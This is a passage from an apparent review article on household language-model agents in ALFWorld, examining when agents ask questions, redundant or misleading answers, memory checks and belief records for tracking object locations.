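| Random question when the acting model was unsure | 29.5% | 0.52 |
| All answers at the start | 32.0% | 3.24 |
| Learned questions, at the start only | 32.7% | 0.37 |
| Learned questions, at any time | 33.6% | 0.71 |

Asking random questions accounted for 9.6 of the 15.3 points between the best agent and the one that never asked, so most of the gain came from having answers at all. Learning what to ask had a clearer effect on the number of questions, since the best agent did slightly better than the one with every answer while asking less than a quarter as many. These agents were not language models in the current sense, and their tasks were short pieces of chores, so the exact proportions may not carry over to ALFWorld. But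 reporting only success rates could easily hide an agent's skill in choosing what to ask.

### The simulated answerer

Chen and colleagues used Vicuna-7B instead of a person to answer the agent's questions. For each room, a program takes the true location of every object from the simulator and writes a list of statements such as "apple 1 is in fridge 1". Vicuna-7B reads this list, the agent's question, and four example questions with correct replies.

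The researchers tested the answerer's accuracy with five questions in each of eight rooms. It answered 29 of the 40 correctly (72.5%) and made at least one mistake in every room. With so few questions, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 84%. The questions are easy to answer from the list it was given, so the errors come from the answerer rather than from missing information.

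The researchers' example of the answerer contains an error of this kind. Someone asks where to find the dish sponge. The room's list has one, on dining table 2, but the reply gives three, in a garbage can and in drawers 3 and 4, which aren't on the list. The reply matches, word for word, the answer to the same question in the first worked example, which describes a different kitchen.

If this is a real reply, the answerer copied its prompt much as ReAct copied the lettuce sentence. The reply could also be a mistake made in preparing the illustration. Its list of objects also appears in a worked example, this one from the prompt for another version of the game, so the researchers may have accidentally combined parts of two examples.

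A wrong answer can still be useful. When the task was to put a spray bottle on a toilet, the answerer told the agent that bottle 3 was on the countertop. The agent went there, found bottle 1, and took it. In another episode, in what appears to be the same room, bottle 3 is in the garbage can, so the answerer had the right location for a spray bottle but the wrong bottle number. Any spray bottle would do, and the agent finished in four physical actions, while ReAct needed 12. It isn't clear whether the accuracy check would have marked such a reply as wrong.

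An agent that goes to the wrong place because of a false answer hasn't taken an ungrounded action as defined earlier, because the answerer supplied the fact. A researcher who counts only ungrounded actions would miss this problem. The more important test is whether the agent changes its plan when it arrives and sees something else, as it did at the countertop. Asking again after discovering the error would not be redundant either, since the earlier answer was false.

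A weak answerer can also make asking look less valuable than it is. *ReSpAct* tested this in a simulated online shop with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The success rate was 8% without questions, 12% when a simulated user answered them and 50% when a human did. The humans may have volunteered more than the agent asked for, so more accurate answers may not explain the whole difference.

### Ambiguous ALFWorld

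In plain ALFWorld, an agent asked to put a mug on a shelf can use any mug. In Ambiguous ALFWorld, a variant by Chen and colleagues, the task is complete only when one particular mug is on the shelf, and the request doesn't identify that mug. The answerer's prompt identifies the target object in an extra sentence, such as "You are looking for spatula 1."

This makes the question more valuable, because looking around the room can't reveal which mug the person wants. The agent can only ask or try the mugs one at a time. Trying them works because the game ends as soon as the right one is in place. In a real home, the person would have to notice the wrong mug and say so.

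If a room has $n$ mugs and each is equally likely to be the right one, an agent that tries them in turn makes $(n-1)/2$ wrong deliveries on average. Heating and delivering a mug takes about six commands: going to the mug, taking it, going to the microwave, heating it, going to the destination and putting it down. A correct answer therefore saves about three commands when there are two mugs and six when there are three.

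In one successful episode, the agent has to put a hot mug in a cabinet. It asks where the mug is, and the answerer replies that mug 1 is on a countertop and mug 2 is in the microwave. The agent notes that there are several mugs and asks which one the person prefers. The answerer says mug 1, and the agent heats it and puts it in the cabinet. The second question depended on the first reply, because a reply that mentioned only one mug would not have shown the agent that the request was ambiguous.

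The researchers contrast this episode with ReAct's failed search for an egg in the same kitchen. The comparison makes the agent that asks look better than it should, because the two had different tasks. ReAct repeatedly passed mug 1 on the countertop while looking for the egg, so it could easily have found a mug there, but it would still have had to guess which mug the person wanted.

With two examples in its prompt, the asking agent completed 45% of the ambiguous tasks in familiar rooms and 37% in unfamiliar ones. Both figures are 11 points below Vicuna-7B's results in plain ALFWorld. A version fine-tuned on 1,500 recorded episodes reached 54% and 43%. ReAct did worse throughout, as expected, since it could not find out which object counted.

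### Questions that lead nowhere

Some of the failures begin with a false assumption. In one episode, the agent asks where the eggs are and learns that both are in the garbage can. It decides that it can't use them, writes that it needs to buy more, and asks where the nearest grocery store is. ALFWorld has no shops, and the eggs in the garbage can would have counted toward the task.

The agent assumed the eggs were unusable, which would be reasonable in a real kitchen. But it had neither observed nor been told this, and it could have asked whether they were usable. An answerer can also prevent the problem by volunteering the missing fact. In a similar episode from *ReSpAct*, the simulated user sends the agent to the garbage can for a tomato and adds that the tomato "wasn't that stale".

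In another episode, the agent comes to a closed safe and asks how to open it. It then asks whether there is a key or a code somewhere in the house, and then whether a keychain holds a clue. The safe isn't locked, and the agent could have opened it in one step with the command "open safe 1". The answerer couldn't correct the agent because it only had information about where objects were. A later answerer, in *ZeroHero* (2026), replies from a private list that includes object locations and instructions for heating, cooling, cleaning and examining things.

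An agent can waste a person's time even when it asks only for information it doesn't have. The questions about the shop and the key were not redundant, because the history didn't contain their answers, but no truthful answer would have brought the agent closer to finishing.

In the spatula episode, from Ambiguous ALFWorld, the agent fails in another way. It has to clean a spatula and put it in a drawer, and it learns that one is on a countertop and another is in the sink. It asks, "Which spatula do you prefer?" The answerer says that this depends on personal preference. The agent writes that it now understands the task, then asks the same question again. This time the answerer says it isn't sure and asks for information about each spatula. The agent repeats its question three more times and gets the same request at least twice more.

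Chen and colleagues blame the answerer, whose prompt named the right spatula and included a worked example of the same question about a spatula, with a usable reply. But the agent could also have recovered. It knew where both spatulas were, so it could have supplied the information that the answerer requested. It could have asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether the person wanted spatula 1. Or it could have cleaned one spatula, put it in the drawer and tried the other if the episode did not end.

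A program that counts repeated questions would record four redundant ones here, but none are redundant by the definition used in this reference, because the history never contained the answer. Better memory helps an agent that forgets what it has heard, but this agent needed to recognise that the answerer wasn't helping.

The value of information gives a rough rule for when to stop asking. With two spatulas, a usable answer saves about half a delivery, or roughly three commands. If $u$ is the probability that asking again will produce such an answer, the expected saving is $3u$ commands, so a question that takes one step is worthwhile only if $u$ is above one third. After one vague reply, $u$ might still be that high, but after several identical ones it is very unlikely to be.

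Agents can learn to adjust to an unhelpful answerer. In one test, Gao and colleagues had the answerer ignore half of all questions about locations. Location questions fell from 65% to 47% of the trained agent's questions, while questions about which way to turn rose from 21% to 38%. Its success rate fell only from 33.6% to 32.2%. An agent that chose its questions at random kept asking about locations as often as before, and its success rate fell from 28.4% to 26.0%.

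Chen and colleagues don't report how often these failures occurred. Redundant questions are also hard to study in plain or Ambiguous ALFWorld, because each episode ends after one task. The agent usually asks about an object before seeing it, and has little reason to ask again after delivering it.

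## Remembering instead of asking again: Multiround ALFWorld

Chen and colleagues built Multiround ALFWorld to test whether an agent remembers what it has seen and heard. When the agent finishes a task, a program randomly picks another in the same room, and objects stay where the agent left them. If the agent passed a mug while fetching a pen, or asked about the mug two tasks ago, it can go straight to the mug when a new task requires one.

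The score is the number of tasks the agent completes within 50 steps. Reasoning steps and questions seem to count toward the 50, because the published runs number them together with the commands and stop at around 50. The ReAct agent that delivered a pencil instead of a pen was playing this version, and it scored 1 because it had already moved a phone.

### A memory check before each question

At the start of each task, the agent names the object it needs and writes what it remembers about it, including anything the answerer has told it. It asks only if it remembers nothing. For a mug it hasn't seen or been told about, it writes "query: mug > I have never seen mug before" and asks where the mug is. If it has seen two pencils on dining table 1, it writes down both pencils and their location and goes to get one.

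The agent makes this check in a reasoning step, so its only memory is the text of its history, whereas later systems keep a separate record outside the model. After several tasks, the history contains dozens of observations. The model has to find the lines that mention the object and work out which are still true, and it can fail in several ways.

| What the check gives | What the history contains | Likely result |
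|---|---|---|
| "Never seen" | The object's location | A redundant question |
| A location | No mention of the object | An ungrounded action |
| An outdated or false location | A later observation of the object elsewhere | A wasted trip |

The check covers only the location of the object the task requires. It wouldn't stop an agent from asking twice whether a plate is clean or which of two mugs the person wants.

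In the prompted version, the agent learns when to ask from one example run, in which the researchers decided by hand whether each question was necessary. They used one example instead of two because runs with several tasks are long and the model can read only a limited amount of text at once.

### Fine-tuning the agent to remember

Chen and colleagues suspected that one example was not enough for such long runs, so they also fine-tuned the model. A program generated the training runs from the solutions that come with ALFWorld and the simulator's record of where everything was, and it filled in the questions from templates. The answers also came from the simulator, so they were always true.

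The model learned from two datasets, one of memory checks and one of expert moves. In a memory check, the model is given the history and the name of an object, and the correct output is the object's location or a statement that the agent has never seen it. The researchers added checks for objects chosen at random from the room, so a bathroom run might include a check for a candle when the task needed soap. Without these, the model would have practised only on objects that the tasks required.

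The expert moves include reasoning steps, questions and physical actions. A model that learns only from flawless runs has no examples of what to do after a mistake. The program therefore inserted random commands with a probability of 20% and adjusted the rest of the plan so that the run still succeeded. If the expert is heading for the toilet and the program sends it to shelf 2 instead, the detour stays in the history, and the model learns to go on from the shelf to the toilet. Training skips the detour itself, so the model doesn't learn to make it. Detours may also give the agent more to remember, since they show it places it had no reason to visit.

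The training minimises a loss, a number that is large when the model gives low probability to the correct moves:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T_i} \log \pi(a_t^i \mid \tau_t^i)\cdot \mathbb{1}[n_t^i = 0].$$

Here $N$ is the number of training runs and $T_i$ is the last step of run $i$. At step $t$ of that run, $\tau_t^i$ is the task and history so far, $a_t^i$ is the recorded move, and $\pi$ is the model's probability for that move. The label $n_t^i$ is 1 for a random command and 0 otherwise, so the last factor removes random commands from the sum. A move with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.1 adds about 2.3. Memory checks work the same way, with the object's name added to the input and the correct answer as the output.

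The researchers used LoRA, which leaves the model's original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones. They report using 500 runs in the main text but 1,500 in Appendix E. The larger number may be a mistake, because in an early version of the paper they give 500 in both places and use 1,500 only for Ambiguous ALFWorld.

### Six tasks in one bathroom

In one published run, apparently by the fine-tuned agent, the agent completes six tasks in 49 steps.

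| Task | Result of the memory check | Question? | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put toilet paper in a drawer | Never seen | Yes | 10 |
| Put a candle on a shelf | Candle 1 on the toilet | No | 7 |
| Put toilet paper in the garbage can | Roll 1 in drawer 1, roll 2 in drawer 2 | No | 7 |
| Put a soap bottle on the toilet | Never seen | Yes | 9 |
| Put a cloth on the countertop | Never seen | Yes | 9 |
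| Put toilet paper on a shelf | Roll 1 in the garbage can, roll 2 in drawer 2 | No | 7 |

None of the agent's three questions was redundant. It asked about toilet paper, soap bottles and cloths before it had come across any of them.

The agent had gone to the toilet for a roll of paper, and the simulator listed a candle there too. When the next task called for a candle, the agent went back and took it without asking where to find one.

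Roll 1 was harder to track because the agent moved it from the toilet to drawer 1 and later to the garbage can. By the sixth task, the history listed three locations for roll 1, and the agent correctly chose the latest. A model that simply repeated the answerer's reply would have gone back to the toilet.

### A false answer that outlasts three observations

The agent did worse with roll 2. The answerer had told it that roll 1 was on the toilet and roll 2 was in drawer 2. When the agent reached the toilet, it saw both rolls there. It saw roll 2 there again when it came back for the candle and when it delivered the soap bottle. Yet in both later checks for toilet paper, it wrote that roll 2 was in drawer 2, which it had never opened. Chen and colleagues count both checks as successes and don't mention the error.

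The agent recalled the candle from the toilet, so it had not simply overlooked what was there. The difference may be that the history already contained a conflicting location for roll 2. The answerer's reply has almost the same form as a memory check, so the model could have copied it and updated only the roll that the agent had moved.

The training data may also have contributed. All the answers in the training runs were true, so an observation could contradict an answer only after the agent had moved something. The model could learn to update an object's location after moving it without learning that an answer might have been false from the start. In the test runs, the answerer often made mistakes. One run can't show which explanation is right, or how common the error is.

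The answerer was also wrong about the cloths. It said one was in the bathtub, one on the dresser and one in drawer 2, but the agent found all three in the bathtub. The agent had already seen during the previous task that there was no cloth on the dresser. None of these false answers added any steps, because each time the agent went for the object the answerer had named first, and the location given for that object was correct. If a task had required both rolls of toilet paper, the agent would probably have made an unnecessary trip to drawer 2.

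The score therefore doesn't reflect the error at all. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory in language-model agents, argues that reaching a goal with a corrupted belief is a failure even when the task score is positive. It describes EMEM, a test by Rasheed and Kabtoul that draws on psychological studies of human memory. One of the abilities EMEM covers is source monitoring, or keeping track of where a memory came from. The agent's memory checks don't include source monitoring. The entry "Toiletpaper 2 is in drawer 2" looks the same whether the agent saw the roll there or only heard about it. If each entry included its source and the step at which the agent learned it, a simple rule could replace an earlier answer with a later observation.

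An agent has a harder decision when a user's answer corrects something it observed earlier, because someone may have moved the object since. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) studies such corrections in ALFWorld with simulated users. People can misremember where an object is or name the wrong receptacle, so an agent shouldn't accept every correction, but it shouldn't reject them all either. The study stresses that a household agent can also go and look before it changes anything.

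Looking often takes only a few steps. Suppose the agent has seen a roll on the toilet, and a person then tells it that the roll is in drawer 2. Assume the roll is in one of these places, and let $p$ be the probability that the person is right. Checking the toilet takes one step, while going to the drawer and opening it takes two. Starting with the toilet takes $1 + 2p$ steps on average, and starting with the drawer takes $2 + (1-p) = 3 - p$. The agent should start with the toilet unless $p$ is greater than two thirds. Either way, it finds the roll within three steps and doesn't have to ask again.

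A researcher could also trace when the false belief about roll 2 began. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) examines how ReAct-style agents neglect their own observations. It adds a yes-or-no question to the history, such as "Is the key currently in the box?", and compares the scores the model gives to "yes" and "no", correcting for any bias the question introduces. Asking about drawer 2 in this way after each visit to the toilet would show whether the agent ever changed its belief. If it did, the false location must have returned when the agent wrote its next check.

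Newer models can also give too much weight to a false statement, at least in a visual setting. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026), agents read a false description of their own body colour while a mirror showed the true one. The best model, GPT 5.1, succeeded only about 52% of the time.

### What the scores leave open

The fine-tuned agent completed more than twice as many tasks as the prompted one.

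| Average number of tasks completed in 50 steps | Familiar rooms | Unfamiliar rooms |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Mostly below 0.1 | Mostly below 0.1 |
| Asking, with one example | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Asking, fine-tuned | 2.4 | 2.1 |

ReAct's score is little evidence of how well it remembers. With Vicuna-7B, ReAct rarely completed the single task in plain ALFWorld, so it would hardly ever reach a second task here. Both published runs are better than average for their method. The ReAct run completed one task, and if the average is below 0.1, at most one run in ten could do that. The other run completed six tasks, far above its method's average of 2.4.

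Redundant questions have only a small effect on the score. In the bathroom run, each question took two steps, one to decide to ask and one to ask. If the agent had asked at the start of every task, the six tasks would have taken 55 steps instead of 49, and it would have finished only five of them in time. Remembering therefore let the agent complete one extra task in an unusually good run. An average run has far fewer chances to remember something, so the steps saved by not asking can't explain much of the gap between 0.98 and 2.4.

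Repeated questions might do more harm than those two steps suggest, because every new answer can be wrong. The answerer may also have kept giving objects' starting locations, as the formal model implies. If so, asking about roll 1 again after putting it in drawer 1 would have sent the agent back to the toilet. The published run doesn't show whether the answerer did this, because the agent never asks about an object it has moved.

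A simple calculation shows how the gap could arise without any difference in memory. Suppose an agent completes each task with probability $p$ and gets stuck for good the first time it fails. It completes at least one task with probability $p$, at least two with probability $p^2$, and so on. If the step limit is ignored, the expected number of completed tasks is

$$p + p^2 + p^3 + \dots = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

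In familiar rooms, an average of 0.98 corresponds to a $p$ of about 49%, and an average of 2.4 to about 71%. An agent could therefore improve this much just by getting better at carrying out each task, without remembering anything from earlier ones. The prompted agent's 49% is also no better than the 56% it achieved in plain ALFWorld, where it had two examples and nothing to remember from earlier tasks.

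Chen and colleagues report how many questions the agent asked, but not how many were redundant. The agent averaged 2.53 questions per successful episode in Multiround ALFWorld, compared with 1.1 in plain ALFWorld. They don't explain what counts as success in an episode with no final task. If the agent completed six tasks in each of those episodes, it asked fewer than one question for every two tasks. If it completed only two, it asked more than one question per task, and some may well have been redundant.

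A program could count the redundant questions directly. For each question about an object's location, it would search the history for an earlier observation or answer that gave the location, then use the simulator's record to see whether the object was still there. It could also compare each memory check with the history, which would have caught the error about roll 2.

The fine-tuned agent had seen hundreds of runs, with practice at recovering from random commands, while the prompted agent had seen one, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the memory check. Chen and colleagues did not train an agent on the same expert moves without the memory checks. If that agent also completed about 2.4 tasks but asked more redundant questions, the check would be improving the agent's memory without raising its score.

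## Agents that keep a record of where things are

In Multiround ALFWorld, the agent had the whole run in its prompt but struggled to find the right line. Many agents trained on ALFWorld see far less of their run, so they can lose a fact soon after observing it.

### A history of two moves

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, using GiGPO's prompt format. Before each move, the prompt gives the task, the current observation, the list of valid commands, and the two most recent observations with the commands that followed them. If the agent sees a mug on the desk, for example, that observation is no longer in the prompt three moves later. The agent reasons before each command, but the history omits this reasoning, so the agent can't use it to record the mug's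 location for later moves.

If such an agent then asked a person where the mug was, the question would be redundant, because the agent had already observed the answer. But no model could have known this, because the program had cut the line from the prompt. The agent that delivered a pencil in Multiround ALFWorld failed differently, because it overlooked two pens listed in its history. A longer history or a separate record can fix the first problem, but the second requires a way to get the model to use the text it already has. A researcher can tell which problem occurred by saving the prompt for each move and checking whether it contained the fact.

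The short history does surprisingly little harm in plain ALFWorld, where the agents of Zhang and colleagues completed 93.7% and 96.3% of tasks late in training. One likely reason is that they finish quickly, which leaves little time to forget anything. The smaller agent's average training episode shrank from about 29 steps to 10 as it improved. The list of valid commands also shows the agent where it can go, but not where it has searched. If it circles among four countertops, the record of each visit has dropped out of the prompt by the time it returns.

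The two-move limit is a design choice. *AgentOCR* (2026) trains ALFWorld agents on the full history of up to 50 steps, in a prompt of up to 5,120 tokens. *MemHarness* (2026) keeps only the most recent observations in the prompt and adds a memory bank of experiences from similar tasks. An agent could use such a bank to recall how to heat an egg, but not where the egg is in this room. Outside households, *MNIST-PRO* (2026) varied how many past views an agent could see while it searched an image for digits one small patch at a time. Every model needed fewer search steps with a longer history, especially when the agent had to keep track of several digits.

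### Writing down the state at every step

StateAct, a method by Rozanov and Rei, keeps the full history in the prompt and is designed to make the model use it. Before each command, the model writes its goal, its current state and, where useful, a thought. In the published prompt for heating tasks, the state is the agent's location and what it is carrying. An agent standing in front of an apple would write that its goal is to put a hot apple in the fridge, that it is at dining table 1 and that it is holding nothing.

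With GPT-3.5, this raised the success rate from 64% to 77% and cut the average number of steps from 31.5 to 19.1. Mixtral-8x22B improved from 73% to 84%, and GPT-4o-mini from 68% to 72%. Five smaller open models rose from 58% to 66% on average, but most of that gain came from Qwen2.5-7B, which went from 10% to 46%. The other four gained about 1.5 points on average.

Rozanov and Rei also tested the parts separately on the five open models. The table shows average success rates.

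| What the agent writes before each command | Without the goal | With the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 51% | 63% |
| State | 51% | 56% |
| Thought | 58% | 65% |
| State and thought | 58% | 66% |

Repeating the goal helped in every row. Writing down the state added nothing without the goal, and with the goal it either lowered the average by seven points or raised it by one. (A second table in the paper lists the last figure as 68% because its score for one model is higher.) Results varied widely between models. Adding the state to ReAct raised Qwen2.5-7B from 10% to 44% but lowered Mistral-24B from 44% to 21%.

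The step counts follow a different pattern with GPT-3.5, where the state seems to have saved more steps than the goal reminder did. StateAct averaged 19.1 steps with both, 22.5 without the state, and 20.1 without the goal reminder.

The format of the record mattered too. When Rozanov and Rei had GPT-3.5 write the same information in JSON, a structured data format, StateAct's success rate fell from 77% to 59%, while ReAct's barely changed.

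Rozanov and Rei checked the model's entries against a simple program that tracked the agent's commands and the simulator's replies, and 88% of them matched. An error rate of 12% is high for facts as basic as where the agent is standing and what it is holding, which the program could have recorded instead of the model. False entries also stay in the history for the model to read later.

StateAct's record doesn't include where objects are, so even a perfect record would do little to prevent redundant questions about them. An agent that saw a mug 15 steps ago still has to find that observation in its history.

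### Letting a program keep the record

ALFWorld's observations follow fixed patterns, so a short program can extract the facts from them. In *RLiD*, Ziyi Chen, Yan Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a small agent such a record, listing its location, what it is holding, the contents of the places it has visited, the places it hasn't visited and the operations it has completed. With the record, a trained Qwen2.5-1.5B model completed all 134 unseen games and all 140 games in familiar rooms. Without it, the success rate was 90.5%. Knowing where objects are may account for only part of the difference, because the record also includes unvisited places and completed operations.

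*Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that uses a graph to store what the agent finds. With Qwen3, the system completed 97% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 61% for ReAct and 91% for ExpeL, which retrieves written lessons from earlier tasks. These comparisons are between whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of the graph.

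Such records contain what the agent has observed, and the belief-based world model of Kumar and colleagues adds an estimate of what it hasn't seen. One part of the model holds known facts, and rules update them from the simulator's text. For each receptacle, it stores whether it is open, whether the agent has seen inside, and what was there. For each object the agent has seen, it stores the location and whether the object is clean, heated or cooled. The other part stores the probability that each receptacle in the room contains the object the task requires. The model doesn't store estimates for other objects, but the program can calculate one if the agent asks about them.

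In this record, a closed cabinet still counts as unsearched if the agent has only walked up to it. This rule would have kept ReAct from falsely concluding that cabinet 9 held no egg.

The agent consults the record by writing a query in place of a command. It can ask where an object is, what a receptacle contains, whether it has searched a receptacle, or what the overall state is. The query goes to the agent's own memory, so it doesn't bother anyone, and it doesn't use up a step. The only limit is that ten queries in a row end the episode.

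### How the probabilities change

At the start, the program gives equal probability to every receptacle of a type that ALFWorld allows for that object. If there are $n$ such receptacles, each gets $1/n$, and all others get zero.

Let $b(r)$ be the probability that the object is in receptacle $r$. If the agent looks in receptacle $s$ and the object isn't there, $b(s)$ becomes zero, and the program scales up the others so that they again add up to 1:

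$$b_{\text{new}}(r) = \frac{b(r)}{1 - b(s)} \quad \text{for every } r \neq s.$$

This update follows Bayes' rule, assuming a search never misses an object that is there. If the agent sees the object, the receptacle holding it gets probability 1 and the others get 0.

Suppose a mug could be in any of nine places. The last column shows how many more places the agent would have to search on average, including the one where it finds the mug.

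| What the agent has seen | Probability for each unsearched place | Places still to search |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1/9 | 5 |
| One place without the mug | 1/8 | 4.5 |
| Two places without the mug | 1/7 | 4 |
| Three places without the mug | 1/6 | 3.5 |
| The mug, in the fourth place | 0 (and 1 for the fourth) | 0 |

After the third empty place, for instance, the formula gives $\frac{1/7}{1 - 1/7} = \frac{1}{6}$.

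An agent could use these probabilities to decide whether to ask a person. With six closed places left, for instance, an answer certain to be right would save 5 steps on average. Kumar and colleagues didn't test this, because their agents had nobody to ask.

### Tests of the belief record

Kumar and colleagues tested three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Sonnet 4.6, without training any of them. Each model used either ReAct or ReflAct, a similar method in which the agent first writes a sentence comparing its situation with its goal. The agents played under four conditions: no help, the belief record alone, a checker called WALL-E alone, and both together. WALL-E checks each command before the agent carries it out. If it predicts that the command will fail, it explains why, and the agent can choose again without losing a step.

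Combining the record with the checker improved every agent over its unaided version and generally worked better than either alone. They address different errors, since the record guides the search and the checker catches commands that won't work. Llama with ReAct improved with either one and improved more with both.

The record helped Sonnet finish one game that it had failed with only the checker. The task was to heat an egg and put it in the garbage can, where the egg already was. With only the checker, Sonnet searched the fridge and countertops, then shelves, cabinets, drawers and stove burners, until it ran out of its 30 steps. With the record, it first asked where the egg might be and received seven places, each with a probability of 0.14. It searched five of them, asked again and learned that only the sink and the garbage can remained, at 0.50 each. It then found the egg in the garbage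 can and finished the task in 20 steps.

The record had ruled out 18 of the room's 25 receptacles before the agent moved, because ALFWorld never puts eggs in them. An agent couldn't learn that by looking around one room, so some of the benefit came from giving it the simulator's placement rules.

Kumar and colleagues tested Llama and Qwen with a version of the record that kept the known facts but dropped the probabilities, to separate the effect of memory from that of belief. If the agent asked about an egg it hadn't seen, it learned only that it hadn't seen one. This memory helped in some settings, but the full record consistently did better. Kumar and colleagues conclude that an explicit estimate of the unknown is useful in itself. However, removing the estimate also removed the placement rules. A fairer test would start with equal probability for all 25 receptacles. That record would amount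 to a list of the places the agent hasn't searched, and it might do little better than memory alone.

A further experiment made objects more likely to be in some places than others. For each type of object, the program ranked the allowed receptacles and gave the $k$-th a probability proportional to $1/k^{1.25}$. With seven receptacles, the first would hold the object about 46% of the time and the last about 4%. An agent that searched in ranked order would need to check 2.4 receptacles on average to find the object, compared with 4 for an agent that searched in random order.

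The unaided agents did worse under this arrangement than under the original, perhaps because the favoured places didn't match their expectations. The belief record restored most of their performance. Kumar and colleagues also tried a record that listed the possible places in random order, without probabilities. By the end of the episode, agents with this version had done about as well as those with the full record, but they had taken longer. The agents therefore used the probabilities to decide where to look first.

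### Seeing an answer and still wanting to ask

A model may not use a fact even when it is available. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Qian and colleagues in which agents had access to a perfect simulator but often failed to consult it when it would have helped. The memory check in Multiround ALFWorld addresses this by making the agent recall what it knows before each question.

*On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) studies how models value information they already have, using simulated interviews about controversial topics such as school uniforms. At each step, a model receives seven opinions that the interviewee might hold and rates how valuable it would be to learn about each one. The rating is the probability that the model assigns to answering "Yes" when asked whether the information is valuable. A program selects the opinion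 with the highest rating, and the interviewee confirms it half the time, at random. Each model completed 100 interviews of 100 steps with each of three random seeds, or 30,000 steps in all.

Some of the opinions closely resembled ones the interviewee had already confirmed. The model rated these twice, once with the earlier exchanges on that topic in the prompt and once without. In the main experiment, the prompt also included the statement that repeated information is less valuable. A second version left that statement out.

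| Model | Told that repetition matters: rating without history → with history | Not told: rating without history → with history |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.96 → 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.82 → 0.26 | 0.90 → 0.89 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.63 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.95 |
| Ministral 14B | 0.87 → 0.63 | 0.88 → 0.92 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.93 → 0.71 | 0.95 → 0.96 |

Without the instruction, showing the history made almost no difference, even though it contained a nearly identical opinion that the interviewee had confirmed. With the instruction, the three larger models in the table rated the repeated opinions lower when they could see the history, and Qwen2.5-14B's ratings fell sharply. The two smaller models rated them slightly higher.

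The ratings also changed what the program chose. With the instruction, the program chose 21% of such repeats when Qwen2.5-14B was not shown the history and 4% when it was. For Llama 70B the share fell from 22% to 3%, while for Qwen2.5-7B it stayed at about 28%. The larger models in the table also lowered their ratings less when the interviewee had declined to confirm the similar opinion, which makes sense because the matter was then less settled.

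Asking about similar opinions differs somewhat from asking twice where a mug is, because two arguments against school uniforms can be different in a way that matters, and a person may hold one and not the other. The models also rated ready-made options instead of writing their own questions. The result may still apply to household agents, and researchers could easily test this by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that a repeated question wastes the person's time, then counting the redundant questions that remain. If a small model still repeats questions, a program could check the record before passing a question on to the person.

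### Wrong entries and moved objects

A program can store false information as reliably as true information. In the egg game, Sonnet tried to heat the egg before going to the microwave. The checker correctly rejected the command, but its message included the false rule that the egg had to be inside the microwave. In ALFWorld, the agent has to be holding the egg. Sonnet put the egg in, tried to heat it, closed the door, tried again, opened the door and took the egg out before heating it successfully. It wasted 6 of the episode's 20 steps because of the false advice.

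An answerer can introduce errors too, such as the false location for a roll of toilet paper in the Multiround ALFWorld bathroom. Kumar and colleagues' rules would have corrected that entry as soon as the agent saw the roll, because the rules take an object's location from the simulator's text. A record that included a person's answers would need a rule for how much to trust them. Suppose all nine places are equally likely at first, the person is right 72.5% of the time, and wrong answers are spread evenly. If the person names drawer 2, the record should give it a probability of 0.725 and each of the other eight places about 0.034. If the roll isn't in drawer 2, the same update as before raises each of the others to 1/8.

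The belief record works less well when somebody else moves an object. After the agent sees the mug on the desk, the desk has probability 1. If the agent comes back and the mug is gone, the update formula divides by $1 - 1 = 0$ and is undefined. A place that the agent has already searched also stays at probability 0, even if someone has since put the mug there. Neither problem arises in ALFWorld, because only the agent moves objects there.

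A record for a shared home could allow for the chance that someone has moved an object. If $q$ is the probability that someone has moved the mug, the desk has probability $1 - q$ and the other eight places share $q$ equally. When the agent finds the desk empty, the probability for each of the eight rises to 1/8 and the agent can start searching again. The hard part is choosing $q$, which should grow with time and depends on the object, since people move mugs more often than toasters.

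Entries can also state when the agent learned each fact. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) examines how extra text that is not meant to mislead affects agents. Because any action in ALFWorld can make a sentence about an object's location false, the researchers inserted only copies of real observations, labelled with the step number, so that none would read as a claim about the present. An entry that puts the mug on the desk at step 12 remains true after someone moves the mug, and the agent can tell how old the information is.

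A record of the room also can't show what the person wants, such as which of several mugs they mean in Ambiguous ALFWorld. In Kumar and colleagues' record, the goal consists of the type of object, what to do to it, the type of destination and the number required. The program reads these from the task at the start and never changes them. An extra field could store the person's choice so that the agent needn't ask again, but the agent would first have to notice that the request left the choice open.

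## Recognising an incomplete request: ALFWorld-Clarification

If an agent is told to "put a mug somewhere" and doesn't notice that the destination is missing, it will choose one itself. Matsnev (2026) introduced ALFWorld-Clarification in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* to test whether agents notice such gaps.

### Tasks with a part missing

Matsnev took ALFWorld tasks and shortened half of them by randomly removing either the object or the destination, which produces goals such as "put something in container" or "put a mug somewhere". The agent has one extra command, which requests clarification. If it uses this command on a shortened task, it receives the full original goal and carries on.

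| | Agent requests clarification | Agent never requests it |
|---|---|---|
| **Instruction incomplete** | Needed request | Missed request |
| **Instruction complete** | Needless request | Correct decision to proceed |

If the agent asks for clarification it doesn't need, the question is redundant because the agent has already read the whole goal. Guessing when it should have asked is an ungrounded action.

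Precision is the share of the agent's requests that were needed, and recall is the share of needed requests that it made. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low:

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The score depends only on whether the agent made at least one request during the episode. An agent that asks before it moves scores the same as one that asks after carrying the wrong object around for 20 steps. The score also doesn't penalise redundant questions asked after the agent has received the full goal.

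### Rating the instruction separately

Earlier methods of this kind have the model report a single confidence score at each step. Matsnev argues that this score mixes doubt about the next action with doubt about whether the instruction is complete. An agent told to put a mug on the desk may have little confidence that it should open cabinet 3, but its instruction is complete and it should keep searching. An agent told only to put a mug somewhere may be very confident about picking up the mug in front of it, although it needs to ask where to put it.

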